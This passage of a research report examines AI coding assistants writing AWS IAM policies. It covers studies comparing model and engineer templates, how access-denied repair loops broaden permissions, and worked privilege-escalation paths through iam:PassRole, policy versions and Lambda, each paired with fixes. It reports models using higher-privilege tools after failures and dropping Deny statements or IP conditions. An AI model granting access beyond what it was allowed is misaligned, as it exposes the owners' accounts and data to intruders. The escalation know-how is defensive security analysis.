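| Identity and access management | 2,849 | 7.3% |
| Logging and monitoring | 2,149 | 5.5% |
| Encryption | 2,140 | 5.5% |
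| Other | 27,111 | 69.9% |

Identity and access management makes up about a quarter of the categorised findings, but the true share could be quite different. Shaw attributes the "Other" category mainly to Checkov rules that have no clear place in the scheme. However, Checkov reported only 14,017 findings in total, so at least 13,094 of the uncategorised findings must come from Trivy and KICS, and some of those could concern permissions.

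The category also contains findings that have little to do with broad permissions. The dataset's page, *GenIaC SecBench*, shows a sample of findings from one AWS template by Claude Opus 4.6, in which four different rules have the label "IAM":

- The template should encrypt a firewall policy with a key that the customer manages.
- A database cluster should let users log in through IAM.
- An encryption key should have a defined policy.
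- An encryption key has a "vulnerable" policy.

The firewall rule is about encryption and probably has its label only because its description contains the word "policy". The database rule is meant to increase the use of IAM, and the third is about a missing policy. Only the fourth could indicate excessive access, and it concerns a policy attached to a key, not a role's permissions. The figure of 2,849 is therefore not a count of overly broad policies, though one template isn't enough to tell how common such labels are.

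Shaw also doesn't provide a human figure to compare it with. The paper compares models and engineers only on all findings combined, and the tables on the dataset's page don't include a human baseline for IAM. Another researcher could calculate one from the dataset's raw linter results for the human templates, but would need to choose the relevant rules individually because the existing labels are unreliable. Shaw writes that over-broad role grants remain a dominant failure whether the author is a person or a model. The category counts can't support this claim because they don't separate role grants from other IAM findings.

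The other template studies don't compare assistants' IAM policies with engineers'. Vargas and colleagues used 17 tasks covering S3 storage, KMS keys and private networks. They left IAM for future work and had no human templates for comparison. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, had 11 models write Terraform templates for 458 tasks. Checkov typically reported about 5 to 15 broken rules per template, but the researchers didn't separate the IAM rules from the rest. Their benchmark includes a reference template for every task, which they used to check whether the models had declared the right resources. Running Checkov on the reference templates as well would have given a baseline for the same tasks.

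In the Text-to-Terraform tests, the rules that templates broke most often required event notifications for a storage bucket (583 failures), a copy of the bucket in another region (534) and logs of network traffic (229). A template can break all three without granting anyone excessive access. Hase and colleagues found that about 70% of the broken rules had a severity of "low" or "info", and that templates with more types of resources tended to break more rules.

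A template with a safer policy can get more linter findings than one with a more permissive policy. For example, one template for the upload function described earlier might have the exact two-action policy but leave out the bucket's event notifications, second copy and access log. Another might include all three features but allow s3:* on every bucket in the account. If the linter reports each omission once and the wildcard once, the first template gets three findings and the second gets one.

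A count of findings is therefore a poor measure of permissiveness, even when researchers match the templates by size. The gap that Shaw measured could consist largely of missing logs, backups and encryption settings. The published totals are also consistent with the models' IAM policies being much broader than the engineers', with that difference hidden among thousands of other findings.

### How broad engineers' own policies are

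Engineers' own IAM policies tend to be broad, so they are a low standard for comparison. Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured this in 789 serverless applications, which run as individual functions on AWS Lambda. They collected the code in October 2025 from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, a rough sign that other developers found them useful. All of the applications used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool whose configuration file can contain the IAM policy, so the researchers could compare each policy with the code beside it.

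| Property of the application | Share |
|---|---|
| One policy shared by all functions, with no separate policies | 88.6% |
| At least one wildcard in the actions | 23.3% |
| At least one wildcard in the resources | 79.8% |
| Wildcards in both | 21.0% |
| More permissions than the code needs | 47.7% |
| Unneeded permissions that could help an intruder escalate access | 18.8% |

The resource wildcards vary in seriousness. Some match only names with a certain prefix, which may be all that a developer can specify in advance. But 354 applications, or 45%, used Resource "*" for at least some permissions. Of the 184 applications with action wildcards, 163 used them to cover a whole service, while ten allowed every action in every service.

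The figures for wildcards are more reliable than those for excess permissions, because the researchers could read wildcards directly from the policies. To estimate the excess, their tool, PrivLess, traced each function's calls to AWS and identified the permissions those calls require. It can miss calls made through third-party libraries and so count a necessary permission as excess. It also keeps some permissions that the code doesn't visibly use, in case the function needs them indirectly, which lowers the estimate.

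The true share of applications with excess permissions is probably higher than 47.7%. The researchers found excess permissions in 59.2% of the applications with action wildcards. That would mean the wildcards in the other 40.8% granted nothing unnecessary, which is hard to believe when most of the wildcards cover an entire service. They also report that only 26.1% of applications received permissions that closely matched their needs.

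The 18.8% figure is also uncertain. The researchers give it alongside a count of 93 applications, but 93 is 11.8% of 789, and they don't explain the difference. The average permission counts are even less reliable. The introduction gives a mean of 418.75 granted permissions per application, while the results section gives 683.37. The study also counts s3:* as 106 actions in one place and 229 in another. The shares of applications with wildcards don't depend on these permission counts.

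Some of the excess permissions had built up for reasons that would not apply to a new template. One application still had 126 permissions for Rekognition, the AWS image-analysis service, though none of its functions called it. The researchers suggest that developers declare such permissions for features they never build or later remove. In another application, 517 of 570 granted permissions came from a wildcard for CodeDeploy, a deployment service that the running functions did not need. Because a model writing a template for a new project has no abandoned features to provide for, a fair comparison should use new projects for both engineers and models, or follow the models' templates over several years of changes.

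None of the studies by Shaw, Vargas and colleagues, or Hase and colleagues includes equivalent shares for model-written templates. The AWS experiments and Sherman's student project, both described earlier, don't include them either.

The engineers' figures may include some policies written by assistants. By October 2025, many developers were using AI tools, and 69% of the repositories that passed the researchers' first filter had changed within the past year. Yeboah-Duako and Datta don't describe checking who or what wrote the policies. Their results are best read as describing public serverless code in 2025, most of it probably written by people.

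### Whether permissive public code explains the gap

Language models learn to write templates largely from public code. Shaw suggests that this may explain the gap, because permissive defaults are common in public repositories. The 12 configurations came from six companies but all had similar ratios, which suggests a cause that the models share. If this explanation is right, a developer could not avoid the problem by switching to another company's model.

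Some evidence suggests that old public code influences what models write. Vargas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models used outdated Terraform syntax, including an old way of setting access to a storage bucket. The researchers attribute this to training data that predates the current version. If models reproduce old syntax, they could also reproduce old security practices. Nearly half of the public serverless applications use `Resource "*"`, so there are many bad examples to learn from.

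However, Shaw's human baseline also came from public repositories. A model that wrote like the average public template should have matched that baseline, yet the models' templates had several times as many findings per resource. The explanation could still hold if the three repositories are better than most public code, which is possible because many of their files are curated examples. The study doesn't include a sample of ordinary public templates that could settle the question.

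The ratios may also be similar because all the models received the same tasks, more than half of which asked for an insecure setting. Models that follow instructions would give similar answers to those tasks whatever their training data. When Shaw left out those tasks, the range widened from 3.21–3.87 to 2.40–3.87. Omissions could also produce much of the gap, even without permissive examples in the training data. A model given a one-sentence request for a bucket may leave out logging and replication because the request didn't mention them.

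Changing the training data tests its influence more directly. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) further trained CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on examples of nine common weaknesses in infrastructure code, including "admin by default", which means giving default users administrator rights. They measured how well the model recognised the weaknesses while writing or inspecting code, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every weakness and raises no false alarms. The score rose from about 0.3 to between 0.771 and 0.858. An early version of GPT-4 scored well below that, between 0.549 and 0.592.

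This shows that the right examples can greatly improve how a model handles security, but not that permissive examples caused the original weakness, because the researchers added new material without changing the model's earlier training. Testing that claim would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the permissive templates, then comparing the IAM policies they write.

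## What happens to a policy when an assistant fixes an access-denied error?

A policy usually gets broader when an assistant fixes an access-denied error, because the usual fix adds a permission and no later step removes one. The error disappears whether the assistant adds only the missing permission or a wildcard that grants far more. None of the studies described below measures how often assistants choose the wildcard. The closest evidence comes from tests of related tasks and from studies of human administrators, who often grant too much access.

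### The repair loop

The repair usually takes several rounds of the same steps:

1. The program runs and sends a request to a cloud service.
2. AWS checks the request against the policies that apply to it, refuses it and returns an error.
3. The developer pastes the error into the assistant, or an agent reads it from the program's output.
4. The assistant proposes a change to the policy.
5. The developer, or an agent with enough access, applies the change and runs the program again.

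The loop of fixing permissions and rerunning the code ends when a run produces no error. Some tools have this loop built in. AWS's announcement of IAM Policy Autopilot describes a coding assistant that calls the tool after an access-denied error. The tool proposes a permissions fix and applies it once the developer approves.

For the upload function described earlier, the error could look like this:

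```text
User: arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/upload-role/upload-function
is not authorized to perform: s3:PutObject
on resource: arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/report.pdf
because no identity-based policy allows the s3:PutObject action
```

According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, most access-denied messages include the caller, the action, the resource and the type of policy responsible. The wording also shows whether the denial is implicit ("because no identity-based policy allows") or explicit ("with an explicit deny in").

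For explicit denials, the message may also identify the policy by its ARN. AWS (2026) announced this change in January, and it reached S3 on 13 August, according to Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026). AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that the ARN appears only when the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy. The message never includes the policy's text or conditions, so an assistant needs separate permission to read them.

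An assistant that has only the message lacks much of what it needs for an exact repair:

- **Other missing permissions.** The message covers one refused request, and the program may need further permissions later in the run.
- **Other policies that block the request.** If several types of policy deny it, AWS names only one type. If several policies of the same type deny it, the message doesn't give their number.
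- **The exact resource, in some cases.** AWS's sample messages for secretsmanager:GetSecretValue, which reads stored passwords and keys, either omit the resource or give it as `secret:*`. An assistant that copied this pattern into the role's policy would let the program read every secret in that region of the account.
- **Whether the program should have the access.** AWS would return the same message to a program doing its job and to one under an intruder's control.

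### One missing permission per run

Suppose a program archives reports. It lists the files in an inbox bucket, opens one, reads its tags to choose a new name, stores a copy in an archive bucket and deletes the original. Only the archive bucket uses KMS encryption. The program needs six actions, but its role allows only one, s3:ListBucket. The program stops at the first access-denied error, so each run reveals one more missing action.

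| Run | Where the program stops | Action added in an exact repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening the report | s3:GetObject |
| 2 | Reading its tags | s3:GetObjectTagging |
| 3 | Storing the copy | s3:PutObject |
| 4 | Storing the copy, when S3 asks KMS for a key | kms:GenerateDataKey |
| 5 | Deleting the original | s3:DeleteObject |
| 6 | Nowhere; the run succeeds | None |

Adding only the missing permission each time takes five rounds. If the assistant instead grants `s3:*` after the first error, the second run has no S3 errors and fails only at the encryption key, which takes one more fix. The table compares the results, using Yeboah-Duako and Datta's count of 106 S3 actions.

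| Repair | Rounds | Actions allowed at the end | Overpermissioning factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each missing action | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Add s3:*, then kms:GenerateDataKey | 2 | 107 | 17.8 |
| Allow "*" | 1 | over 20,000 | over 3,000 |

The program works equally well under all three policies, and engineers have a strong reason to prefer the repairs that take fewer rounds. AWS Fundamentals' *Your IAM Wildcards Are a Tooling Problem* summarises a Reddit discussion in which one engineer refused to go through 30 rounds of ten-minute deployments, or five hours, to fix a permissions problem. At that pace, an exact repair of the archiving program's policy would take 50 minutes, and a full wildcard would take ten. An agent that deploys its own changes would spare the developer most of this work, but it could still choose a wildcard to save rounds.

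One missing permission also hid another in a real application. When Filieri and colleagues ran the chatbot's api-handler with a policy from IAM Policy Autopilot, 12 of 16 test scenarios failed because the policy lacked ssm:GetParameter. One of those scenarios also needed secretsmanager:GetSecretValue, but the first failure hid the fact that the policy lacked this permission too. Adding ssm:GetParameter alone would not have fixed the handler.

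An assistant can avoid many of these rounds by reading the program as well as the error. When given the source code, Claude Opus 4.6 listed nearly all the actions the policy needed, but it would probably still have needed an error message to discover the KMS permission.

### Why the excess stays

A missing permission causes an error on the next run, but an excess permission doesn't, so a developer who grants too much may never find out. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe the same problem among server and database administrators. Users report denied requests but rarely notice or complain about excess access, which is often discovered only after an attacker has used it.

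An access-denied error therefore gives the assistant a reason to add permissions, but a successful run gives it no reason to remove any. Finding unnecessary permissions takes a separate test, such as removing actions and rerunning the program. A developer who has just got the program working has little incentive to run a test that might break it.

A policy linter can supply some of the missing feedback, but an assistant may pass the linter's checks without narrowing the policy. *TerraProbe* (2026) describes nine repairs to Terraform templates that passed every automated check and still had a wildcard resource in the IAM policy.

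### When adding a permission is the wrong repair

Some access-denied errors have causes outside the role's permissions policy, so adding an Allow statement to that policy cannot fix them. The reason in the error message often shows where the cause is.

| Reason in the message | Cause | Where to look for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit deny | A Deny statement matches the request | The request itself, or the Deny statement if it is out of date |
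| No service control policy allows the action | The organisation's limits leave the action out | The organisation's policy |
| No permissions boundary allows the action | A cap on this role's permissions leaves the action out | The boundary |
| No session policy allows the action | A limit set for this temporary session leaves the action out | The program that started the session |
| No role trust policy allows sts:AssumeRole | The target role does not accept this caller | The target role's trust policy |

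An assistant that overlooks the reason for the denial might add s3:PutObject, see the same error, and try s3:* and then "*". None of these would work, but all would remain in the policy unless someone removed them. A correct fix can also appear to fail, because AWS names only one type of policy in the error. If both the organisation's limits and the role's policy leave out an action, the program will still be denied access after only one is fixed.

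Fixing an explicit denial carries an additional risk because the Deny statement may be a deliberate safeguard. On its troubleshooting page, AWS tells readers to remove the statement, but in its article on the newer error messages, it says to do so only if the statement no longer applies. An assistant can't tell from the error whether the statement still applies. If it followed the troubleshooting page and had enough access, it could remove a protection for the whole organisation.

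Sometimes the right fix doesn't involve a policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* describes a user who gets an explicit denial for iam:DeleteVirtualMFADevice when trying to set up a login device. A likely cause is that someone started the setup earlier and cancelled it, and broader permissions would not address the unfinished setup.

Organisation-wide limits apply even to administrators. In one AWS example, a service control policy blocks every S3 action for an account's root user, who could otherwise do almost anything in the account. If a similar policy blocked a program's role from using S3, attaching AdministratorAccess to the role would not remove the block, but it would give the program administrator rights over everything that the organisation's limits did not block.

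When a trust policy causes the error, an assistant can edit the wrong role. If the target role's trust policy doesn't allow the caller, granting the caller sts:AssumeRole on "*" won't fix the error, but it may let the caller assume other roles in the account that accept any identity with this permission. Changing the target role's trust policy to accept everyone would fix the error, but it would also open the role to identities in other companies' accounts.

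A mistyped file name can also look like a permission problem. According to AWS Fundamentals, when a program requests an S3 file that doesn't exist, S3 returns "access denied" instead of "not found" if the caller lacks s3:ListBucket. This keeps callers from learning which files exist in a bucket they can't list. Suppose a developer mistypes a file name and the assistant responds to the error by granting s3:*. The wildcard includes s3:ListBucket, so the next run returns "not found", and the developer spots the typo and corrects it. The program now works and the wildcard appears to have helped, although correcting the name would have been enough.

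### Tests of models on related tasks

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) is the closest controlled test. It had small open models repair 282 faulty AWS policies collected from re:Post, AWS's user forum. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading coding assistants. Each model received a policy and a list of 10 to 50 requests. The repaired policy had to allow about 60% of the requests and deny the rest. A solver checked each attempt, and the model could try up to five times.

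With ten requests, CodeLlama-7B fully repaired 48.2% of the policies. The rate rose to 84.0% when the researchers also told the model which statement had caused each wrong decision, or that no statement covered the request. With 50 requests, the model fully repaired seven policies with this information and none without it. Since the information clearly helped on the shorter lists, AWS's more detailed error messages may help assistants too, but they identify at most a policy, not the statement within it.

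Hall and colleagues observed that CodeLlama-7B avoided overly permissive wildcards and listed specific requests instead, but they don't report how often. Their test also penalized broad policies, since one that allowed everything would have decided only about 60% of the requests correctly. A real access-denied error comes with no list of requests to deny, so a policy that allows everything resolves it.

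The model also widened some policies without using wildcards. Some partly successful repairs left out explicit Deny statements, and some failed ones dropped conditions that limited access to certain IP addresses.

In another test, the researchers checked whether a repair also worked for similar requests that the model had not seen. If the policy had to allow access to data1, data2 and data3, a model could allow data* instead of listing every item. The repaired policies gave the correct result for 79.9% of the unseen requests without the diagnosis and 84.9% with it. Generalising this way saves later rounds of repair, but it can also grant too much access. Whether data* is right depends on what else has a name starting with "data", which neither the error nor the policy shows.

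*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tool failures lead agents to use more access than they need. The researchers gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors. They counted how often a model used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the lower-privilege ones.

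The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made a clear difference even for GPT-5.2, which chose a higher-privilege tool in 5 cases before trying a lower-privilege one, in 13 cases after trying one, and in 35 after trying two.

The failures had nothing to do with permissions, so using more access was never justified. After an access-denied error, however, the program may need another permission. The results suggest that repeated failures could lead some assistants to grant broader access, but they don't show what an assistant would write in an IAM policy.

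### How people handle the same errors

Human administrators often grant too much access when they fix access-denied errors. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied real cases in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, and according to Shen and colleagues, 38.1% of the fixes introduced a security misconfiguration. Many came from trial and error by administrators who had misunderstood the cause.

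Shen and colleagues then gave five real problems to 20 participants, 11 of them professionals and nine graduate students. Without help, 44.0% of the fixes were insecure. With the researchers' tool, which suggests several possible fixes and is designed to keep each one narrow, 2.0% were. These percentages are consistent with 22 insecure fixes in 50 attempts without the tool and one in 50 with it, so the sample is small. The wider evaluation covered software such as web servers and databases, not AWS policies.

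These results show that a cautious assistant could improve on common practice, but they don't measure how often assistants grant too much access. In one Apache web server case that Shen and colleagues cite, the top-voted forum answer was to turn off access control completely. Models trained on public forums may have learned from a lot of similar advice.

Engineers' accounts give more detail about how they use assistants than about which permissions the assistants grant. In the AWS Fundamentals post, an engineer reports not having written an IAM policy by hand for months. An agent reads the code and writes the policy, and the engineer reviews it. The recommended prompt forbids wildcards in actions and asks the model to list any permissions it was unsure about. The engineer still runs Checkov on every change because, in their experience, models write wildcards as readily as tired engineers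 do. The post doesn't include the agent's policies or the number that needed correcting, and it describes writing new policies more than fixing access-denied errors.

Usuda, an engineer who writes for Classmethod's technical blog, describes fixing an access-denied error by pasting only the error message into IAM Policy Autopilot's repair command, which he says solves the problem right away. His account shows how little attention a routine repair may get, but the command is not a language model, so the example isn't evidence of how a model would choose between an exact action and a wildcard.

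### An experiment that would give a rate

Researchers could measure the effect of the loop using the ten test applications and minimal policies that Filieri and colleagues have published. An experimenter could remove several actions from each minimal policy, run the program, give the resulting error to an assistant, and apply its edit. The experimenter would repeat this until the program worked or the assistant reached a fixed number of rounds.

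The main result would be the share of repaired policies that allow at least one request the original minimal policy refused. A solver could check this, including differences in resources and conditions. The same model should also write a policy for each program from scratch, so that the experiment can separate the effect of the errors from the model's general tendency to write broad policies.

The experiment should vary what the assistant receives. Some runs would include only the error, and others would add the source code or an instruction to grant as little access as possible. Some runs should use an access-denied error that adding a permission can't properly fix, such as one caused by an organisation-wide limit or a mistyped file name. In those runs, the experimenter would record whether the assistant found the cause, and which permissions it left in the policy after they failed to fix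 the error.

Engineers should repair the same programs to provide a human baseline. A separate group could review the assistant's proposed edits before the experimenter applied them. The share of unnecessary permissions the reviewers rejected would measure how much protection human approval provides.

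## How does an overly broad policy lead to administrator access?

An overly broad policy leads to administrator access when it lets its holder change permissions, take over another identity or run code under a stronger role. An administrator can perform any action on any resource in the account, except those the organisation's limits block. A policy can lead to that access even when none of its permissions look administrative. For example, permission to create and run functions and to choose the role they run under can be enough.

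### Direct misuse and escalation

Most excess permissions offer no route to administrator access, but an intruder can still do harm with them. If the upload function had s3:* on every bucket, someone who took control of it could read or delete another application's customer files. This direct misuse is limited to what the policy allows. In escalation, the intruder uses one permission to obtain others that the policy doesn't grant, and can end up able to read every bucket even if the policy includes no S3 actions.

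Direct misuse is probably a more common danger than escalation. In the serverless applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied, 69.2% of the excess permissions in applications with wildcards were for critical data services such as S3 and DynamoDB. The study's permission counts are inconsistent, so this share is approximate. Only 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions that could help with escalation, and 12 applications had unneeded permissions that could help an intruder avoid detection.

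*AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, published in 2018 by the security-testing company Rhino Security Labs, lists 21 escalation methods and the permissions each one needs. For seven of them, the stated impact is full administrator access. The other 14 give the intruder only the permissions of an existing user, group, role or unused policy version, which may add many permissions or none.

The methods work in practice. Bishop Fox's *Escalator to the Cloud* describes how a tester at another security company tried all 21. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a newer catalogue of 65 paths. The lab built a deployable test for each path to avoid publishing any that fail. These tests used accounts set up to be vulnerable, so they don't show how many real accounts are vulnerable.

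### Changing one's own permissions

IAM is itself a service with actions, and some of those actions edit policies. A program that may use them on its own role can remove its own limits. Three actions do this in different ways:

- **iam:AttachRolePolicy** attaches an existing managed policy to a role. An intruder in the upload function could attach AdministratorAccess to the function's role.
- **iam:PutRolePolicy** writes an inline policy, which is stored in the role itself. The intruder chooses the text, so it can allow every action on every resource.
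- **iam:CreatePolicyVersion** adds a new version of a managed policy. The intruder needs a policy that the customer owns and that already applies to the intruder's role, because customers can't edit the policies AWS maintains.

A new policy version has no effect until it becomes the default. Rhino Security Labs points out that the caller can make it the default while creating it, without iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion, the separate permission for changing the default. A reviewer might wrongly expect the absence of that permission to block the third method.

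iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion is dangerous by itself if an older version of the policy was broader. Suppose an assistant writes a policy that allows "*", and an engineer later narrows it by creating a second version. The first version stays in the account until someone deletes it. A program with iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion could restore it and get back everything the engineer removed.

Whether these actions are harmful depends on the resource field. With Resource "*", an intruder who has permission to attach policies to roles can attach them to any role, including their own. If the permission covers only a role the intruder can't use, it doesn't directly give them anything.

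### Taking over another identity

An intruder can also take on another identity without changing their own permissions, for example by editing a role's trust policy. With iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, they can add themselves to the trust policy of a role such as a database administrator's, then use sts:AssumeRole to take on that role. The role's permissions policy doesn't change.

An intruder can also create or change credentials for an IAM user, an identity that can have a password and long-term access keys. iam:CreateAccessKey creates a key that lets the intruder act as that user, unless the user already has two keys, the maximum. iam:CreateLoginProfile sets a password for a user without one, and iam:UpdateLoginProfile changes an existing password.

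A developer could have a good reason to grant iam:CreateAccessKey, such as letting users replace their own keys. A policy statement that limits each user to their own identity does this safely, but one that allows the action on Resource "*" lets any of those users create keys for an administrator.

An intruder who takes over another identity gains only that identity's permissions. Someone who can only create credentials therefore gains little in an account without powerful IAM users. But Datadog Security Labs notes that moving to another ordinary identity is still serious if that identity can read sensitive data.

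### Passing a stronger role to a service

Many AWS services run code or create resources under a role that the customer chooses. The upload function, for example, runs under upload-role. Without a further check, anyone who could create a function could also choose an administrator role for it. The iam:PassRole permission provides that check by setting which roles a person or program may pass to a service.

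AWS gives the example of Alice, whose own policy grants no S3 permissions. If she can pass a service a role that has S3 access, the service can perform S3 actions on her behalf.

According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, three conditions must hold before the service can use the role:

- The caller has iam:PassRole for that role, and no other policy blocks it.
- The role's trust policy accepts the service.
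- The caller and the role are in the same account.

iam:PassRole is unusual because no API operation has that name. AWS checks it as part of another request, such as the one that creates a function. The account's activity log therefore has no entry for passing a role, and an investigator has to look for the role's name in the record of the function's creation.

The same method works with many services. Rhino Security Labs describes it for Lambda, EC2 virtual machines, the data-processing services Glue and Data Pipeline, and CloudFormation, which can create resources under a role passed to it. New services create new versions. The Datadog catalogue includes one that uses AgentCore's code interpreter and requires iam:PassRole and three AgentCore actions. In the chatbot test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote policies with the wildcard bedrock-agentcore:*, which includes all three actions.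 An attacker with those permissions would need only iam:PassRole and a suitable role to complete the path.

### A deployment policy that leads to administrator access

Suppose a company uses an automated deployment job to publish its Lambda functions, including the upload function. An assistant writes this policy for the job:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
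      "Action": ["lambda:*", "iam:PassRole"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The account also contains a role called account-setup, which has AdministratorAccess. An engineer created it for a function that configures new projects, so its trust policy allows Lambda to assume it.

An intruder who controls the job can create a function with their own code, choose account-setup as its role and run it, which gives the code administrator access. The job's policy allows this even though it grants no access to storage or databases and contains only one IAM action. The table shows what each step needs.

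| Step | Condition | Why the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a function | The job has lambda:CreateFunction | lambda:* includes it |
| Choose the function's role | The job has iam:PassRole for a role in the same account | "*" matches every role in the account |
| Lambda takes on the role | The role's trust policy accepts Lambda | account-setup names Lambda |
| Run the function | The job has lambda:InvokeFunction, or something else starts the function | lambda:* includes it |
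| Act as administrator | The role has administrator permissions | account-setup has AdministratorAccess |

The code could make the access permanent by attaching AdministratorAccess to the job's own role, but this isn't necessary because the intruder can keep acting through the function.

Removing lambda:InvokeFunction would not reliably block this path. An intruder could use lambda:CreateEventSourceMapping to connect the function to a database table, so that a new entry in the table runs the function. Another path in the Datadog catalogue uses lambda:AddPermission, which can allow an AWS service or another account to invoke a function.

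Attackers target the credentials of deployment jobs. The PyPI page for *tfprivesc*, a tool that searches for escalation paths, cites a Google report on an attack that began with a stolen token for GitHub Actions, a service that runs such jobs. The attacker gained full AWS administrator access in under 72 hours.

The repair loop described in the previous section could easily produce the policy in the example. `lambda:*` doesn't include `iam:PassRole`, which belongs to a different service, so a developer who grants only `lambda:*` will get an access-denied error when the job tries to create a function. An assistant may respond by adding `iam:PassRole` to the existing statement, which already has `Resource "*"`. AWS's help page for this error shows a safer repair that limits `iam:PassRole` to one named role and one service.

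### Closing the path

Applied to the example, that repair gives iam:PassRole a statement of its own:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/upload-role",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "iam:PassedToService": "lambda.amazonaws.com" }
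      }
    }
  ]
}
```

If the intruder now tries to create a function under account-setup, AWS refuses the request because the job may pass only upload-role. The intruder can still create functions under upload-role, but these can do no more than the upload function already can.

Restricting the resource field blocks this path to administrator access, but the iam:PassedToService condition alone would not. The condition limits which service may receive a role, and in the example the intruder passes the administrator role to Lambda, which the condition allows. The condition helps when the dangerous role trusts a service other than Lambda.

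Naming one role still leaves another path open. The company probably still has the function for which the engineer created account-setup, and that function already runs as administrator. An intruder could replace its code using lambda:UpdateFunctionCode. AWS's list of Lambda permissions includes an iam:PassRole check for creating a function and for changing its configuration, but not for changing its code. The function already has a role, so the intruder isn't choosing one.

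Datadog Security Labs uses this action as an example of a dangerous permission that may not lead to administrator access. It does so only if the account contains a function whose role has administrator permissions and something runs that function after the change. With lambda:*, the intruder can run it directly. To prevent this too, the policy must limit the Lambda actions to particular functions.

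| Lambda actions allowed | Roles the job may pass | Can it give a function the administrator role? | Can it change the code of a function that already has that role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda:* on all functions | All | Yes | Yes |
| lambda:* on all functions | upload-role | No | Yes |
| lambda:* on the upload function | All | Yes | No |
| lambda:* on the upload function | upload-role | No | No |
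| lambda:UpdateFunctionCode on the upload function | None | No | No |

In the third row, the job can't alter other functions, but it can switch the upload function to the administrator role and then change that function's code. The job needs both limits as long as it has lambda:* and iam:PassRole.

The first four policies have the same overpermissioning factor, but only three of them lead to administrator access in this account. For a program that passes roles, the earlier prompt that told Claude Opus 4.6 to use Resource "*" everywhere would produce a policy like the one in the first row.

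The permissions in the last row are enough for a job that only publishes new code for an existing function. Such a job needs neither a wildcard nor iam:PassRole. An intruder who controls the job can still replace the upload function's code and use the function's access to the bucket, because the new code runs with the function's permissions.

For this reason, AWS advises that the roles a user can pass should not grant more than the user already has, unless the user is an administrator. Following this advice literally would rule out many ordinary deployments, since a deployment job usually doesn't need the permissions of the programs it publishes. A more practical test is whether the company would accept the job having every permission of every role it can pass. It might accept that for upload-role but not for account-setup.

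In Google Cloud, the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission works much like iam:PassRole. A developer who deploys a function needs this permission on the service account the function will run as. If an administrator grants it on the whole project, a developer who can also create functions can run code as any service account in the project, including one with the Owner role. Granting it on a single service account limits the developer to that account, just as naming one role in an iam:PassRole statement limits the user to passing that role.

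### Which wildcards contain these permissions

The table lists some common wildcards, all with Resource "*", and what an intruder would need besides the wildcard to reach administrator access.

| Wildcard | Relevant permissions it includes | What else the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| "*" | All | Nothing; this is already administrator access |
| iam:* | All the IAM actions described above | Nothing; the intruder can attach AdministratorAccess to its own role |
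| iam:Put* | iam:PutRolePolicy | Nothing, if the program runs under a role |
| iam:Create* | iam:CreatePolicyVersion, iam:CreateAccessKey, iam:CreateLoginProfile | An editable policy that applies to the program, or an administrator user |
| iam:Update* | iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, iam:UpdateLoginProfile | An administrator role and sts:AssumeRole, or an administrator user with a password |
| lambda:* | Creating, changing and running functions | A function that already runs as administrator, or iam:PassRole and a suitable role |
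| ec2:* | ec2:RunInstances, which starts a virtual machine | iam:PassRole and an administrator role set up for EC2 |
| cloudformation:* | cloudformation:CreateStack, which creates resources from a template | iam:PassRole and an administrator role that trusts CloudFormation |
| s3:* | None of the permissions in the 2018 catalogue | Useful credentials or code stored in a bucket |

Wildcards for IAM actions are the most dangerous after "*" itself. An assistant might grant iam:* because a program was denied iam:GetRole, which only reads a role's details. The program would then work, but it could also make itself an administrator, whatever else the account contained. Even the much narrower iam:Put* would allow this.

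Whether wildcards for Lambda, EC2 and CloudFormation lead to administrator access depends more on the account. A lambda:* policy could provide no route to administrator access in a new account but provide one a year later, after someone has created an administrator role for a function. A reviewer who sees only the policy can't tell whether such a role exists.

Managed policies can contain the same combinations. AWS describes AWSLambda_FullAccess as granting full access to Lambda and permission to pass roles to it, and mentions no limit on which roles. This is close to the policy in the worked example. AWSLambda_FullAccess also lets its holder list the account's roles and read their policies, which would help an intruder find a useful role to pass.

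By contrast, s3:* doesn't lead directly to administrator access. S3 actions control files, buckets and access to them, but they can't edit a role, create credentials for a user or pass a role to a service that runs code. None of the 21 methods from 2018 uses an S3 action. But s3:* still exposes everything stored in the buckets, so a company whose main asset is its data might suffer as much from it as from a full takeover.

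An intruder can gain administrator access indirectly if a bucket contains something that leads to an identity with more permissions. The intruder might find an administrator's access key in a backup or a configuration file. If a deployment job with administrator access loads its templates from a bucket, the intruder could alter a template and wait for the next deployment. Datadog Security Labs created a category for permissions that may expose stored credentials but had not yet added any paths to it, because it was unsure whether they belonged in the catalogue. Datadog's example is lambda:ListFunctions, which sounds harmless but returns each function's settings, where developers often leave passwords and keys.

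## Which automated checks catch these policies, and what do they miss?

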